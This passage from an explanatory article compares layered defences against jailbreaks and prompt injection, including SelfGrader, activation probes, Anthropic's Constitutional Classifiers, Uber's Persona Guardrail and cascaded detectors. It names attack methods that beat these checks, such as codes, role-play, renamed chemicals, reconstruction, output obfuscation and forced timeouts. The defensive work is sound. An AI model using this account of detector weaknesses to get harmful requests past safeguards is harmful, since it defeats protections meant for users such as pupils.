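By default it blocks any request that scores above 50. Suppose a pupil asks how armies used poison gas in the First World War. Because of its subject, the question might get a maliciousness grade of 60, which alone would be enough to block it. But if the benignness grade is 80, the combined score is 40 and the question goes through. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the benignness grade raised the false positive rate from 1.91% to 29.26%.

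Worked examples in the grading prompt show the model what different grades mean. Removing these examples raised the share of attacks that passed from 2.51% to 70.27%. A deployer can write new examples to suit its own policy, so the examples are another way to supply a policy at run time.

The next table compares SelfGrader with other detectors by the average share of attacks that passed across the six types, the time each check took, and the extra graphics memory it needed. All the guard models in the table checked requests, not answers. The main model took 0.86 seconds to respond without any defence.

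| Detector | What it needs | Attacks passed | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Text and a model that gives token probabilities | 93.7% | 0.20 | 21.5 GB |
| Prompt Guard | Text | 40.7% | 10.28 | 1.1 GB |
| Llama Guard | Text | 70.1% | 0.71 | 22.2 GB |
| WildGuard | Text | 39.0% | 4.77 | 22.7 GB |
| GuardReasoner | Text | 24.1% | 11.90 | 15.3 GB |
| GradSafe | Main model's internals | 62.9% | 3.23 | 50.6 GB |
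| Token Highlighter | Main model's internals | 7.6% | 27.78 | 29.3 GB |
| SelfGrader | Text and a model that gives token scores | 2.5% | 0.77 | 0.6 GB |

GuardReasoner is a guard model that reasons in several steps before its verdict, which helps explain why it took 12 seconds. GradSafe and Token Highlighter use gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its internal numbers. Gradients take a lot of computation, and Token Highlighter also had a high false positive rate. Prompt Guard took 10 seconds, which is surprising for such a small classifier and may be due to how the researchers ran it.

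SelfGrader's memory figure isn't directly comparable with the others because, by default, its grader is the main model, which the deployer has already loaded. If the main model is hosted and the provider doesn't return the necessary token scores, the deployer would need to run a separate grader, which would need its own memory. As with *GuardrailAgent*, the researchers who ran the comparison also designed the winning method.

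The table leaves out QGuard, a detector that prompts a model with a series of yes-or-no safety questions. QGuard stopped every attack, but it also blocked nearly 100% of harmless prompts.

### Activation probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds the results together and adds a constant. It then converts the total into a probability:

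p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The sigmoid function σ turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, 3 gives about 95%, and −5 gives less than 1%.

The main model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred thousand calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

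Training a probe to follow an answer as the model writes it is hard because the training labels cover a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same sentences. If every position counted equally in training, the probe would end up giving that shared opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to positions where the probe gives the highest probability of harm. They also average its totals over 16 tokens in training, and use a running average when the system is live, so that one odd word does not trigger a flag.

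The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get dangerous weapons information from a model. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded, a result nearly as good as that of a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The probe had to read every layer to do this well. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier, which could be a nuisance in chemistry lessons.

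A deployer of a hosted model usually can't use its own probe because the provider returns the answer and discards the activations. A deployer that runs its own model can train a probe on examples labelled under its own policy. It will need to retrain the probe if it changes the main model, because the probe's weights fit one model's activations.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to apply a constitution, a written list of rules that describes both allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. According to Sharma and colleagues, the allowed categories are essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

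The researchers turn the rules into training data using a language model that has not been trained to refuse. The model writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers remove accidental refusals, then translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They add ordinary requests from contractors so that the classifiers are trained on plenty of harmless text. When a new threat appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new data without waiting to collect real attacks.

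The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the main model starts its answer. It learns to block harmful requests and also prompts that set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier doesn't receive the prompt and might not be able to decode the answer.

After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. This works while the answer is streaming, which OpenAI's inline moderation scores cannot do. During training, the classifier increasingly learns from its highest estimate so far, because once it is deployed, a single high estimate is enough to stop an answer.

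Anthropic tested two versions, and their results are easily mistaken for those of a single, more impressive system. The early prototype faced 183 active participants in a bug bounty programme, which offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report appeared to succeed because a fault in the deployment code sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too cautious for public use.

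In a sample of prompts from the programme, about 14% of the attempts succeeded when the main model had only its own safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low probably because many participants had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden information.

The better-known figures come from the later version, which used smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues had already removed prompts that did not work on a model without safety training, so the 86% is a demanding starting point for the test rather than a typical success rate for attackers.

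The later version required 23.7% more computation. It also refused an additional 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000, or about 19 conversations. This increase in refusals was not statistically significant, so the true increase for ordinary users could be lower or somewhat higher. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-protected model to the public for a week. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it, and for the first five days none got it to answer all eight questions. Four eventually did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included codes, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic points out that participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker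 would lack. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a live service could respond to repeated attacks.

### What the 2026 successor changed

Cunningham and colleagues found two main weaknesses in the 2025 design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and has the main model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by giving chemicals the names of food flavourings, so an output classifier that sees only the answer may not flag it.

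These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Attackers who get past the classifiers may receive worse advice, but the difference between the two results suggests that they could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

The first change replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. A strange passage about food flavourings is much easier to recognise as coded text when it is read with the instructions that explain the code. But this classifier cost 50% more to run than the original pair.

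They then reduced the computing required by using a cascade, in which a first classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, around 10% of traffic, to a better classifier. The first classifier uses about a third as much computing as the better one, so the cascade needs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computing required to run the better classifier on all traffic. Newer models and more efficient software reduced this further. The first classifier can be allowed many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

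The final system first screens traffic with an activation probe, which takes little compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines their pre-sigmoid scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The researchers found that the errors of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so each caught some attacks that the other missed.

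The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost compared with the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
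| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less extra compute. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original.

The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could partly be luck. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme had not found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did,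 with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. That comparison uses the 0.38% figure from 2025, which came from different classifiers and rules and a small sample of conversations. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that cascade's refusal rate and its 5.4-fold reduction in computation, so readers may find two sets of headline figures for work with the same name.

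Deployers can't install the final system around another company's model, because its probe reads the activations of the Claude model it protects. Those who build on Claude depend on Anthropic's choice of rules, and the published tests cover only weapons-related questions. A deployer that runs its own model could copy the method. The study assistant's company could write a constitution that allows explanations of how to structure an essay and forbids finished coursework, generate examples of both, and train a small classifier or a probe on them. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more varied rewriting of the examples improved detection, so a small company's modest version is unlikely to match Anthropic's results.

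## Connecting the checks to the application

Most of the services and detectors described so far only return a score or a label. The deployer's application code has to call them at the right time, combine their results and determine what the user sees.

### One request in pseudocode

Pseudocode sets out a program's steps in simplified form. This version handles one message to the study assistant:

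```
answer(message, history, user):
    text = normalise(message)
    documents = search(text), minus any that the jailbreak layer flags

    at the same time, within a time limit:
        content = moderation_api(text)
        attack  = jailbreak_layer(history + text)
    action = policy(content, attack, user)

    if action = "continue":
        draft = main_model(history + message + documents)
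        at the same time, within a time limit:
            content_out = moderation_api(draft)
            attack_out  = jailbreak_layer(history + text + draft)
        action = policy(content_out, attack_out, user, content, attack)

    log the message, draft, scores and action
    if action = "continue", show the draft
    otherwise, respond as the action requires
```

Normalising the message converts it to a standard form, so that unusual characters or a simple encoding can't hide an attack from the detectors. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that standardises Unicode characters, collapses extra spaces, and decodes Base64 and URL encoding. This step is especially useful in front of a service like Google's Model Armor, which does not decode Base64 itself.

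The pseudocode checks the normalised text but gives the model the original message. Otherwise, if a pupil asked for help with a Python program, collapsing the spaces would destroy the indentation that the program needs to run. The drawback is that the model receives slightly different text from what the detectors checked, so a cautious deployer can have the detectors score both versions.

The "policy" function contains the deployer's rules for turning scores into an action.

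### Keeping content scores and attack scores apart

The simplest policy would average the two scores and block anything above a limit. Suppose the chapter on the First World War scores 0.90 for violence and 0.06 for an attack, while the role-play request for a history essay scores 0.06 and 0.90. Both average 0.48, so any limit would either block both or allow both, but the deployer wants to summarise the chapter and decline to write the essay.

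With separate scores, the policy can treat each combination differently:

| | Low attack score | High attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Low content score | Answer normally | Decline the role-play request for an essay and log the attempt |
| High content score | Summarise the war chapter; give a helpline number to a pupil who mentions self-harm | Block a request for weapon instructions hidden in a role-play, and send it for review |

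The scores may also use different scales. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes four categories of harm, each with four levels of severity, and a separate jailbreak classifier that returns only yes or no. A deployer cannot sensibly average "medium violence" with "no jailbreak". Microsoft's *Content filter annotations* shows that the results also list attacks by users separately from attacks hidden in documents, which helps the deployer avoid penalising a pupil for a web page that someone else wrote.

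### Combining detectors of the same kind

A deployer may still have several detectors for the same problem, such as two jailbreak classifiers. The simplest way to combine them is to block a request if any of them flags it. This catches every attack that any detector catches, but it also blocks every harmless request that any detector flags by mistake. If two detectors have false positive rates of 1% and 2%, the combined rate is between 2% and 3%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. For the study assistant, that means 20,000 to 30,000 wrongly blocked requests a day.

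Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested this rule with many combinations of defences. To measure how much the defences worsened answers for ordinary users, they recorded how often a judging model preferred the protected model's answers to those of a reference model. Prompt Guard 2 reduced this rate by 0.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard by 6.7%, and the two together by 7.0%, so adding Prompt Guard 2 to gpt-oss-safeguard reduced it only slightly further.

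OpenAI's moderation service was much more disruptive than the other four output detectors. Automatically blocking answers based on its overall flag reduced the measure by 16.6%, compared with 4.1% to 8.3% for the others. This supports OpenAI's advice against automatic blocking. A deployer that set its own limit for each category might see a smaller reduction.

A weighted score suits detectors that estimate the same thing. If two jailbreak classifiers each have a threshold of 0.80 and score a request at 0.70 and 0.75, the request passes both, but an average with a threshold of 0.70 would flag it. However, the average would allow a request scored at 0.85 and 0.10, which a rule that blocks when either classifier flags a request would stop.

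Cunningham and colleagues combined an activation probe with a separate classifier in this way. They chose the weights using the same attacks they reported results on, which usually makes results look better than they are. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the inflation was probably small. A deployer needs labelled examples to choose the weights and must recheck the weights whenever a vendor updates its model.

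A cascade, like the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers, reduces the cost of using an expensive detector. The idea is older than language models: *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to work from 2001 on finding objects in images. The average cost per request is:

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap first check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive second check, and e is the share of requests that reach the second check. GPT-5.2, which did well as a jailbreak detector in *BELLS-O*, would cost the study assistant about $1,050 a day if it checked every request. If a classifier costing $3 per million requests sent it only 10% of them, the total would be about $108 a day, and only that 10% would wait the extra 1.25 seconds.

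A cascade can't catch an attack that the first detector doesn't pass on. If the first detector passes on 90% of attacks and the second, which uses more compute, catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first detector's threshold low enough to pass on the vast majority of known attacks.

Some cascades pass only uncertain cases to the next stage. The detector in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) stops early when its score is close to 0 or 1, and does more computation when the score falls in between. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, a score of 0.95 leads straight to a flag. This saves more computation than passing on everything suspicious, but the first stage's most confident mistakes then reach users.

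Confidently passing an attack is more dangerous than confidently flagging a harmless request. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor and costs $2.77 per million requests. On familiar attacks, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.968. A fine-tuned language model that cost about five times as much scored 0.974. But the cheap classifier confidently gave unfamiliar attacks low scores, because it relied on vocabulary that those attacks did not use. The cascade forwards only uncertain requests, so it never sent these attacks to the better detector.

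The paper recommends using the resource-intensive stage more often when unfamiliar attacks are common. A deployer could also send that stage a small random sample of the requests that the first detector cleared. This could reveal attacks that the first detector was missing, though it would not stop most of them.

### How much delay the checks add

Suppose an input check takes 80 ms and the main model takes 400 ms to produce its first token. If the code runs the check first, the pupil waits 480 ms for the answer to begin. If it starts both at once and holds the output until the check finishes, the pupil waits 400 ms, because the check finishes before the first token arrives.

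Running the steps one after another takes the sum of their times, while running them together takes as long as the slowest. If the check occasionally takes 900 ms and the other step takes 400 ms, the wait is 1,300 ms in sequence and 900 ms in parallel. The same applies to the two input checks, so a second detector that is faster than the first adds no delay when the two run together.

Running the main model alongside the check has other drawbacks. The deployer pays for answers it then throws away. If the model can use tools, the code has to stop it from sending an email or changing a file before the check finishes. With a hosted model, the provider also receives requests that the deployer later blocks. These could count towards the warnings and loss of access that OpenAI imposes for repeated high-risk requests.

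Luo and Han measured how much delay complete sets of defences added to an 8-billion-parameter main model. Two input detectors and two output detectors added 0.48 seconds on average. A set with a third output detector and a safety reminder in the prompt added 2.16 seconds. The extra detector was GuardReasoner, which is slow and probably explains much of the difference. Using only Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input made the average response 0.02 seconds faster, probably because the main model never had to answer the blocked requests.

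### Checking an answer while it streams

The delay from output checks is harder to hide from the user. Suppose the model produces its first token after 0.4 seconds and then writes 50 tokens a second. A 300-token answer takes about 6.4 seconds to complete, and an 80 ms check brings the total to about 6.5 seconds. If the code holds the whole answer until the check finishes, the pupil sees nothing for 6.5 seconds instead of 0.4.

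Checking in chunks is a compromise. With 50-token chunks, the first is ready after about 1.4 seconds and reaches the pupil at about 1.5 seconds. The code can check each chunk while the model writes the next. Each check should also include the earlier text, because a harmful passage can be split across two chunks and look harmless in each.

By default, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models, releases text only after its filters have checked it. Customers can instead choose the Asynchronous Filter option, which sends text immediately while the filters run. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default for applications that need maximum safety or can't remove text they have already shown. When Microsoft announced the option, it warned that faster streaming comes with weaker real-time checking of small sections of output.

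AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for developers, lists switching to the Asynchronous Filter as a fix for text that arrives slowly and in large chunks. The switch also means that users may see harmful text before the filter blocks it.

If a flag arrives two seconds after the harmful text, the pupil has already received about 100 more tokens, or 75 words. The application can stop the stream and remove the answer from the screen, but the pupil may have already read or copied it. The code also has to act on the flag immediately, which the faulty deployment of Anthropic's prototype did not do.

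Many detectors are poorly suited to partial answers. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) explains that detectors trained on complete answers tend to stop harmful ones late, because they judge better with more text. They may also have to reread the answer from the beginning at every check. For a 300-token answer, that means processing 1,050 tokens with a check every 50 tokens, or 45,150 with a check after every token. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier avoids most of this repeated processing by storing its computations for text it has already read.

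*From Judgment to Interference* proposes training on partial answers instead, using 29,000 exchanges labelled token by token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, a detector that estimates how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished answer are. Its F1 score for streamed answers was 81.9 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for a version of Qwen3Guard designed for streaming. The improvement is small, and prediction risks blocking harmless answers. For example, a history lesson on how chlorine gas affected soldiers could begin in the same way as a dangerous answer about making it, and a detector might stop both.

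### Checking more than the latest message

An attacker can spread a request over several messages, so the jailbreak layer needs the conversation history as well as the latest message. But if the code sends the moderation API the whole conversation as one piece of text, an earlier chapter about war could cause a violence flag on every later question, even one about algebra. The pseudocode therefore gives the jailbreak layer both but sends the moderation API only the latest message. If the history exceeds the detector's input limit, the code has to divide it or keep the most relevant parts.

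Retrieved documents need their own check before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues scan each section of a document for attempts to override the model's instructions or change its role. Their system either removes a suspicious section or passes it on with a warning label. It also labels all text the model receives as coming from the deployer, a document or the user, and tells the model that documents and users may not override the deployer. This rule helps only to the extent that the model follows it, and some attacks are designed to make the model ignore it.

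The code should check what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns. A check on the final answer is too late if the model has already deleted a file or emailed someone's private information. An application that uses OpenAI's inline moderation therefore has to wait for the scores before it runs a tool.

### When a check fails

The code needs a time limit for each check, or one slow service could leave a pupil waiting indefinitely. It also needs a rule for what to do when a check exceeds that limit. Suppose the moderation API fails on one request in 1,000. If the study assistant fails closed, blocking those requests, about 1,000 pupils a day would get an error message. If it fails open, those 1,000 requests would skip the moderation API, although the jailbreak layer and the model's own training would still provide some protection. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, only about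 one of the requests let through each day would be an attack.

That calculation favours failing open, but it assumes that failures happen at random. An attacker who discovers that very long messages cause a timeout can make the check fail every time. Failing closed is safer when the request itself seems to have caused the error, for example because it is too long or the detector can't read it. For a brief network fault, the code can retry or use a small classifier that the deployer runs itself.

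A long outage requires a different plan, since the study assistant averages about 42,000 requests an hour. The deployer could keep the service running with its backup classifier but turn off web search and image uploads until the main check is working again.

The right choice also depends on how much harm an unchecked answer could do. A mistaken summary of a chapter is much less serious than a tool call that sends out pupils' records. OpenAI's sample code for inline moderation raises an exception if either the input or the output check returns an error. Unless the developer handles the exception, the user gets no answer, so the example effectively fails closed.

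### What to do after a flag

Blocking suits clearly dangerous requests, but it is a poor response to a pupil who needs help. A warning can explain what the assistant won't do and offer an acceptable alternative, such as an outline instead of a finished essay. When an attack is suspected, a detailed explanation could help someone improve the next attempt. Ahmed and colleagues' system gives a generic refusal in these cases.

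Their system can also remove the suspicious part of a message and process the rest. This preserves harmless questions when the detector picks the right part. If it removes an important phrase by mistake, the pupil may get a confident answer to an incomplete question.

Another option is to send flagged requests to a weaker model, which may be less able to give detailed dangerous advice. But weaker models are not always harder to jailbreak. Luo and Han tried harmful requests up to 80 times each, without any jailbreak technique. Vicuna, an older small model, gave at least one harmful answer to 98% of the requests, compared with 9% for Llama 2 and 11% for GPT-4o. A deployer should test the backup model against attacks before relying on it. When the main concern is the actions a model might take, keeping the same model but removing its tools is often better.

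Human review works only for a small share of flags. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless prompts in *BELLS-O*. At that rate, the study assistant would get about 23,000 false alarms a day. A reviewer spending two minutes on each could check 240 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 96 reviewers for the false alarms alone. The company could instead reserve review for requests with high content and attack scores, or for signs that a pupil is in danger.

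### Uber's Persona Guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses with its customer-facing AI agents, applications that can use tools to complete tasks. The system checks requests and final answers against a written description of the agent's job. An allowlist describes what the agent may do, and an optional blocklist describes what it must refuse. The system can therefore reject both attacks and harmless requests that are outside the agent's job. The same approach would suit the study assistant's rule against writing coursework.

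The researchers compared four designs for the input check. Two use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

| Design | How it classifies a request | Accuracy | Performance on other agents | Complexity to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Finds the most similar stored examples | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Uses a model trained on the agents' examples | Medium | Medium | Medium |
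| Hybrid | Uses embeddings for clear cases and a language model for the rest | High | High | High |
| Language model classifier | Reads the request with the written rules | High | High | Low |

Embedding search was the fastest, but Uber would have had to maintain a set of examples for every agent. The fine-tuned classifier did worse on new agents and needed retraining when the rules changed. The hybrid, a cascade, received the same ratings as the language model for accuracy and performance on other agents, but Uber chose the language model alone because it was simpler to run. Pal and colleagues give only these broad ratings, so readers can't tell how close the designs were.

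Speed limited Uber's choice of model. Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within 100 ms, and models it called through OpenAI and Anthropic did not do so consistently. It chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. In tests on one agent, this model approved 99–100% of harmless requests but 15% of general attacks. A slower alternative approved 96–99% of the harmless requests and 7% of the attacks.

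The researchers then tested different sets of written rules on 2,000 messages, about half of which the system should have blocked.

| Rules given to the classifier | Accuracy | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Revised allowlist | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
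| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The allowlist helped mostly with off-topic requests. The general description caught 92.6% of attacks but only 57.3% of off-topic messages, while the revised allowlist caught 93.5% of off-topic messages. The comparison somewhat favours the allowlist because the researchers used it to label the test messages. They revised it after studying its errors, but found a similar improvement on messages they had not used for the revision.

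Pal and colleagues conclude that the blocklist is not a useful addition. Adding it to the revised allowlist stopped 27 more messages that should not have passed, but also blocked 46 more harmless ones. The extra false alarms would be hard to justify for an application with mostly harmless traffic, but they might be reasonable for an agent that can transfer money.

Half the checks on one graphics processor finished within about 25 ms and 90% within about 61 ms, excluding network delays. At 30 checks a second, the slowest 1% took more than 100 ms. The study assistant would average about 23 input and output checks a second over a full day, and more during school hours, so it would probably need several processors.

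Uber reports that the system blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages in production and allows less than 2% of those it should stop. The system also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its limit of 4,096 tokens, which includes the rules, and the false-block rate probably leaves out most of these rejections. The limit would be a serious problem for pupils who paste in whole chapters.

The researchers also used language models to attack the system repeatedly. The system blocked over 85% of attacks from the strongest attacker, even when that attacker had the exact allowlist. However, the attacking models often refused to write attacks, so they may have been weaker than a determined person. The evaluation does not cover attacks spread over several messages, instructions hidden in documents, or harmful tool calls made before the final answer.

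### Passing a warning from one layer to the next

If each check returns only "allow" or "block", the output check receives no information about a request that narrowly passed the input check. Ahmed and colleagues' system keeps that information. Its first layer scores each message against two thresholds. It blocks messages that score above the higher threshold and lets those that score between the two continue with a warning flag. The second layer checks and labels retrieved documents. The third checks the answer and may send it to a human reviewer because of the warning flag.

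Ahmed and colleagues tested the system on prompt injections, including direct attempts by users to override the chatbot's instructions. They averaged the results over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input layer only | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Document layer only | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output layer only | 38.6% | 6.7% |
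| NeMo Guardrails, default settings | 35.1% | 8.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The full system added a median delay of 61 ms and did much better than any single layer. But the experiment did not compare it with the same three layers without the warning flag, so it is unclear how much passing the flag helped.

The false positive figures also have problems. The full system includes the input layer, so it should block every harmless query that the input layer blocks alone, yet its rate is 4.8% and the input layer's is 5.1%. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the document layer reduces the number of attacks reaching the output layer, but that doesn't explain a lower rate on harmless queries, which contain no attacks. The test had only 224 harmless queries, so the difference between the two rates is less than one query, but the output layer's 6.7% is harder to reconcile with the full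 system's result. The rate also counts only queries that the system blocked or altered, so it may leave out harmless answers that the system held for human review.

The paper describes sources that total 2,240 attacks, but its table lists 2,840. The researchers also appear to have paraphrased the attacks before dividing them into training and test sets. If so, versions of the same attack could be in both sets, which would make the input layer look better at recognising new attacks than it is.

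Ahmed and colleagues attribute five of the 32 attacks that beat the full system to instructions spread over several turns, although they also say that they tested every attack as a single message. For real conversations, they propose a suspicion score that would carry over from one message to the next but fall over time, so that minor warnings in a long conversation would not add up to a block. They have not yet built or tested it.

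## How much a second detector adds

The usual argument for adding a detector relies on multiplication. If one detector misses 10% of attacks and another also misses 10%, the two together should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with invented rates: if the model refuses 60% of direct prompt injections, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, then 6% get through (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5).

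This calculation is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one detector doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Darapaneni and colleagues explain why misses are often not independent in practice. The same input can fool two detectors built from the same model family, and two detectors trained on English may both fail to read a Telugu message typed in Latin letters.

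### The joint miss rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that two detectors miss. For each attack, a detector scores 1 if it misses the attack and 0 if it catches it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average over all attacks is the joint miss rate.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to jailbreak defences:

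joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each detector misses 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. The table shows the results for 1,000 attacks, of which the first detector misses 100.

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Caught only by the second detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 63 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 36 | 64 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 100 |

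A positive correlation shrinks the gain, but the gain disappears only if the second detector misses every attack that the first one misses. At a correlation of 0.6, the second detector still catches 36 attacks that would otherwise have got through, though the pair misses more than six times as many as multiplying their miss rates would predict.

When the miss rates differ, a second detector can add nothing at a much lower correlation than when they are equal. Suppose a strong detector misses 5% of attacks and a weak one misses 40%, including every attack the strong one misses. The weak detector adds nothing, yet the correlation between their misses is only 0.28, because the weak detector also misses many attacks that the strong one catches. The joint miss rate is therefore a better guide than the correlation to how much a second detector adds.

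Two detectors can also miss the same attacks without sharing a flaw. Suppose one attack in five is hard to recognise, and each detector misses half of the hard attacks and none of the others. Each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses on the hard attacks are independent, 5% of all attacks get past both detectors, five times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that Eckhardt and Lee had already shown that differences in difficulty alone can make independently developed programs fail together.

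### Three measurements of overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two older downloadable models: Vicuna 7B, which is fairly easy to jailbreak, and Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily. The safeguards were:

- a perplexity-style filter that scores short stretches of text
- a statistic that looks for unusual tokens
- an 8-billion-parameter guard model
- an activation probe on an early layer
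- an activation probe on a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- a defence that alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote, like SmoothLLM

The tests used 100 harmful requests and two families of adaptive attack. In one, a program searched for effective combinations of prewritten sentences to put around each request. In the other, an attacking language model used the target's replies to rewrite its prompts. Both searches took the safeguard into account, and each ran three times.

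The study separates three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | What the tester does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attacks each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past both |
| Joint misses | Gives both safeguards the same prompts | Whether both miss the same input, as in the formula |
| Assembled attack success | Attacks the complete system | How often an attacker gets the harmful answer in practice |

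Suppose an attacker gets a request past a perplexity filter with a fluent role-play, and gets the same request past a guard model with a string of odd characters. The two safeguards share a vulnerability, but each might have stopped the prompt that beat the other, so they may have no joint misses. A low joint miss rate on a fixed set of prompts also doesn't show how hard it would be to find a new prompt that passes both. Once connected, the safeguards can also affect each other, for example when one changes the text the next one reads.

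In the sentence-search attack on Vicuna, the safeguards were not independent, but the experiment gives no evidence that any particular pair shared a weakness. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded that by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation.

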